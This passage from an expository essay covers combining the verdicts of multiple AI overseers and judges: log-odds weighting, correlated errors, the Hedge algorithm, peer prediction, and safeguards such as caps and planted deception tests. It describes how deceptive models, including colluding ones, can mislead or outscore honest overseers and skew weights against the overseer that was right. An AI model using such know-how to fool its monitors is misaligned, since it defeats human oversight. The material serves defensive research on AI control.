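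The code reviewer in the earlier example was right 90 times out of 100 and approved a change that two others, each right about 80 times, flagged. If those records are accurate, the approval has a weight of 2.20 and the two flags have a combined weight of 2.77. The evidence favours a bug by 16 to 9, so the two flags should override the approval, even though it came from the reviewer with the best record.

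The company also has to allow for the base rate. If only 1% of changes contain a serious bug, evidence that favors a bug by 16 to 9 raises the chance to about 1.8%. A closer look is still worthwhile if missing a bug would cost more than about 57 times as much as the extra review.

### When the best overseer is weak against deception

Now suppose three overseers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the best overseer outvotes the other two combined. The weighted panel always follows it and is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the panel is right whenever at least two overseers are:

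(0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7) + (2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.868

Weighting therefore gains 3.2 percentage points. But if the best overseer's accuracy falls to 0.5 on deceptive cases while the others stay at 0.7, weighting loses 20 points on those cases. The weighted panel still follows the best overseer and gets 50% right, while the panel with equal votes gets 70% right.

| Share of cases that are deceptive | Weighted panel | Equal votes |
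|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| 5% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| 14% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| 30% | 78.0% | 81.8% |

Weighting does worse on average once more than about 14% of cases are deceptive. If a mistake on a deceptive case counts ten times as much as a mistake on an ordinary case, that threshold falls to about 1.6%.

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) points out that the log-odds rule is optimal when it is given the true accuracies, so the error comes from the accuracy estimates rather than the formula. On deceptive cases the best overseer's true weight is zero, but a record made up mostly of ordinary cases gives it a weight of 2.20. Equal votes help here only because the other two overseers stay accurate on deceptive cases. If deception reduced all three to guessing, the weighted and equal-vote panels would both be right half the time.

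### Correlated errors

The log-odds rule also assumes that one overseer's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. If n overseers are equally variable and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, then

variance of the average verdict = variance of one verdict × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent overseers, the variance would be divided by n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent overseers that would give the same variance:

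effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/r, where r is the correlation, or 2 here.

Kohli applied this formula to the nine judges that sometimes all got the same language questions wrong. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such questions.

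Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined judges from different companies, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. The questions may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree and counted the majority's answer as correct. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent ones.

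Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. This was a weak test of weighting, though. Kohli used each judge's accuracy as its weight, so the best judge counted only about 11% more than the worst. With log-odds weights, the best judge would have counted 58% more.

Following the single best judge did better than either kind of vote on three of four datasets, by 2.5 to 6.5 points. That supports giving a very good overseer a large weight on familiar cases. But the best judge differed even between two datasets that posed the same kind of question, with Qwen3-32B leading on one and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other.

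Correlation among the weaker overseers can strengthen the case for trusting the best one. In the three-overseer example, suppose the two with accuracies of 0.7 always give the same verdict. They then win every vote in which all three count equally, and the panel is right 70% of the time on both ordinary and deceptive cases. Weighting raises accuracy by 20 points on ordinary cases and lowers it by 20 on deceptive ones, so it is better as long as fewer than half of all cases are deceptive.

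A company therefore needs to know how much each overseer improves the group's accuracy, as well as how accurate it is alone. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a measure of this for forecasters, the contribution score, which compares the group's accuracy with and without one person's forecasts. A copy of an existing overseer would score near zero, however accurate it was. Contribution scores have the same weakness as other track records, because overseers that make different mistakes on ordinary cases may still make the same mistakes on deceptive ones.

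### Overseers that see other answers

Overseers can also influence one another directly. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested how seeing other answers changes a judge's verdict. A model answered a question, read six responses attributed to named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six responses and once after seeing them. The researchers wrote the responses, so they could make all six right, all six wrong, or three of each.

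Seeing the responses changed the models' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models' average support for a particular wrong answer rose from 14.2% when they saw no responses to 32.6% when all six responses gave that answer. When all six were correct, it fell only from 14.2% to 9.0%.

They also changed how judges rated an identical answer, though the direction varied by judge. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the six responses were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. These results do not show whether the judges were agreeing with the six responses, because the statistical model did not include whether the rated answer matched them.

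A judge's accuracy when working alone may therefore differ from its accuracy in a group discussion. Averaging the judges' ratings would not reliably fix this, and could hide the problem where opposite shifts cancel out. Guerra and colleagues suggest having a judge rate each answer before seeing the discussion, then recording whether the discussion changes its rating. A company that does this can calculate trust weights from the first ratings, which the other overseers have not influenced. Most of the judges tested were small models, and the discussions were artificial, so the size of the effect in a real panel is uncertain.

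### Updating weights after each case

A company does not have to settle on weights in advance. In 1997 Freund and Schapire, in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced an algorithm called Hedge, which adjusts the weights as results come in. For overseers with yes-or-no verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Give every overseer the same weight.
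2. For each case, pick one overseer at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its verdict.
3. When the correct answer arrives, multiply the weight of every overseer that was wrong by a fixed factor below 1.
4. Use the new weights for the next case.

*Prediction Learning and Games*, a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, proves that with N overseers and n cases, and the right choice of factor,

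expected mistakes ≤ mistakes of the best single overseer + √((n/2) × ln N)

With 10 overseers and 10,000 cases, the last term is √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107. If the best overseer makes 1,000 mistakes, the company's expected number of mistakes is at most about 1,107. The factor is about 0.96, so each mistake reduces an overseer's weight by about 4%. An overseer that has made 50 more mistakes than another has about 12% of the other's weight. If the company does not know the number of cases in advance, it can change the factor as it goes, and the last term rises to about 215.

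The guarantee requires no assumption about where the cases come from. Freund and Schapire even allow an adversary to choose each case after seeing the current weights. Without the random choice in step 2, the guarantee would fail against such an adversary. Suppose two overseers always disagree and the company always follows the one with more weight. The adversary could make the company wrong every time, even though the better overseer would be wrong on at most half the cases.

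Hedge is measured against the best single overseer, but relying on one overseer may not be the best way to use the panel. In the three-overseer example, if 30% of cases are deceptive, the best overseer is right 78% of the time and the others 70%. Hedge would come to rely on the best one, although a majority vote with equal weights would be right 81.8% of the time. The company can avoid this by treating the majority verdict as an extra overseer. With ten overseers, adding an eleventh raises the bound by only about two mistakes.

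### What Hedge needs

Hedge needs the correct answer soon after each case, because it uses outdated weights until then. It also needs to score every overseer, but a company that saves money by consulting one overseer per case learns only whether that one was right. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) describes a variant for this situation, EXP3, whose excess mistakes grow with √(nN) instead of √(n × ln N), so they increase much faster as the panel gets larger.

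Wrong answers do more damage than missing ones. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) cites a result showing that, for overseers whose error rates are otherwise stable, tampering with the scores raises the bound on excess mistakes by an amount proportional to the tampering.

Deception that nobody discovers has the same effect as tampering. Suppose one overseer flags a deceptive output, the others pass it, and the company wrongly concludes that the output was fine. Hedge then reduces the weight of the only overseer that was right. After 50 such cases, that overseer's weight relative to the ones that were fooled would be about 12% of what it would otherwise have been.

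Even with perfect feedback, Hedge does not guarantee that any overseer is good. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) note that no method can beat random guessing in the worst case, so they compare a method with the best available adviser. If the best of ten overseers is wrong 4,000 times in 10,000, Hedge guarantees only that the company will make at most about 4,107 mistakes on average.

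It also doesn't prevent a single irreversible mistake. Every mistake counts equally in the figure of 107. If one kind of mistake could do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the bound on the extra harm rises to that of 107,000 ordinary mistakes, which is no protection over 10,000 cases.

For an irreversible decision, a company could instead let any single overseer stop the action. In the three-overseer example, at least one would flag a deceptive case 95.5% of the time if the overseers err independently. But the rule would also stop about 56% of harmless ordinary cases. That many false alarms is manageable only if such decisions are rare and people have time to review the flagged cases.

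### Peer prediction

When correct answers never become available, peer prediction is meant to identify the better overseers from their answers alone. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because travelling around the circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, but someone who thinks the answer is 3 has no reason to predict that anyone will say 4. We can therefore learn something about who understands the puzzle by comparing how well people predict one another's answers, without knowing the correct answer ourselves.

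For language models, a separate model acts as a reader. It estimates the probability that one participant will give a particular answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

score = ln(probability after reading its answer) − ln(probability before)

If the probability goes from 10% to 40%, the score is ln 4 = 1.39, and if it goes from 10% to 5%, the score is −0.69. Each participant's total includes the scores from every pairing with the others.

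Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, none can expect a higher score by being the only one to lie. When beliefs differ, approximately the same guarantee holds if the group is large and varied enough. Both results assume that the models aim for high scores, but an overseer might accept a low score to get a particular output approved.

The experiments were encouraging but uneven. In one, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from a reader with only 135 million. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost. In another, the honest version of a model scored higher than the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models took part. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general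 knowledge. A company would therefore have to check the method on questions with known answers before using it for a new kind of case.

Collusion can make deceptive models score higher than honest ones. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter reader, honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter reader, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues think weaker readers resist deception better because they depend more on the participants' answers, so a misleading answer makes their predictions more visibly worse. They describe collusion as an unsolved problem.

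Peer prediction can fail even without collusion if overseers make the same mistake. Suppose three overseers flag any code that lacks comments, which has nothing to do with whether it is malicious, while a fourth identifies malicious code perfectly. The first three overseers' verdicts predict one another exactly. The fourth's verdicts do not help predict anyone else's, so the only accurate overseer gets the lowest score.

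### Adjustments to the weights

**Shrunken weights** correct for luck in short records. The plain log-odds formula gives infinite weight to an overseer with no recorded mistakes, even if it has judged only three cases. Berend and Kontorovich show that no single rule is best for every possible set of unknown accuracies, but that starting from a prior for each overseer's accuracy leads to an optimal rule. The company shrinks each score before converting it to a weight. For the judge whose score shrank from 90% to 83.6%, the weight falls from 2.20 to 1.63.

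Shrinkage is the best supported of these adjustments, by both mathematical proof and tests such as the one on batting averages. But it corrects only for chance, so an overseer with a long, accurate record on ordinary cases keeps nearly all its weight when deception begins.

**Keeping a separate record for each type of case** accounts for judges being more accurate on some types than on others. On the questions that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all questions. A unanimous verdict of "contradiction" therefore deserved less trust than other unanimous verdicts. The accuracy of judges of harmful output also varies with the type of attack and the model under review.

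Splitting a judge's record by case type leaves fewer cases behind each score. If a company divides 1,000 scored cases equally among ten types, and judges differ as much within each type as they do overall, the reliability ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.36. To limit this loss, the company can use a few broad types and shrink each judge's score for a type toward its overall score. It can sort cases only by features it can see, such as the task or the stakes, so it can't classify a new case as deceptive before someone has found the deception.

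**Caps** limit the damage when a trusted overseer fails. In the three-overseer example, a cap that stops the best overseer from outvoting the other two lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on ordinary cases and raises it by 20 on deceptive ones. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a rule for short records that sets each weight to the observed accuracy minus one half. This works like a cap because no weight can exceed 0.5, even for a perfect record. The example's accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 give weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the best overseer can tie with the other two but not outvote them.

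They prove that a large enough panel using this rule is almost always right if its members are independent and all clearly better than chance. They acknowledge that the rule can't take full advantage of one exceptionally good overseer. The support for caps is therefore theoretical and depends on the other overseers not sharing the best one's weakness.

**Decay** gives old results less weight than new ones. Stock analysts' older results were less useful for prediction than they would have been if skill were constant, and Guerra and colleagues warn that the judge used in a published study may behave differently after its developer releases a new version. Hedge's usual guarantee compares the company's results with those of the single overseer that is best over the whole period, so it helps little when the best overseer changes. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing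 Environment* (2022) adapts a related algorithm to such changes.

Discounting old results makes the estimate of an overseer's reliability noisier. If each past result counts 1% less with every new case, the record is never more precise than one of about 200 equally weighted cases, however long it runs. Discounting also effectively erases rare evidence, such as an overseer's failure to catch a deception 1,000 cases ago. The company can avoid some of this loss by cutting the weight of old results sharply when the overseer or the model it oversees changes, instead of gradually, and by keeping results on deception for longer than routine ones.

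**Fresh adversarial tests** can measure an overseer's accuracy on deceptive cases, which an ordinary track record does not show. Such tests matter because the ranking of AI lie detectors on prompted lies did not hold for trained lies. Testing a judge on answers known to be correct can also show that it is weaker than it looks. When Guerra and colleagues gave judges correct answers, the judges rated them 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they could see the answer key.

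A company can detect a large drop in an overseer's accuracy with few tests. Suppose it plants 20 deceptions and reduces the overseer's weight if the overseer catches fewer than 15. An overseer that still catches 90% of deceptions would fail this test about 1% of the time, while one that now catches only 50% would pass about 2% of the time. Planted cases cover only known kinds of deception, so testers should keep looking for new kinds. The company should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model under review.
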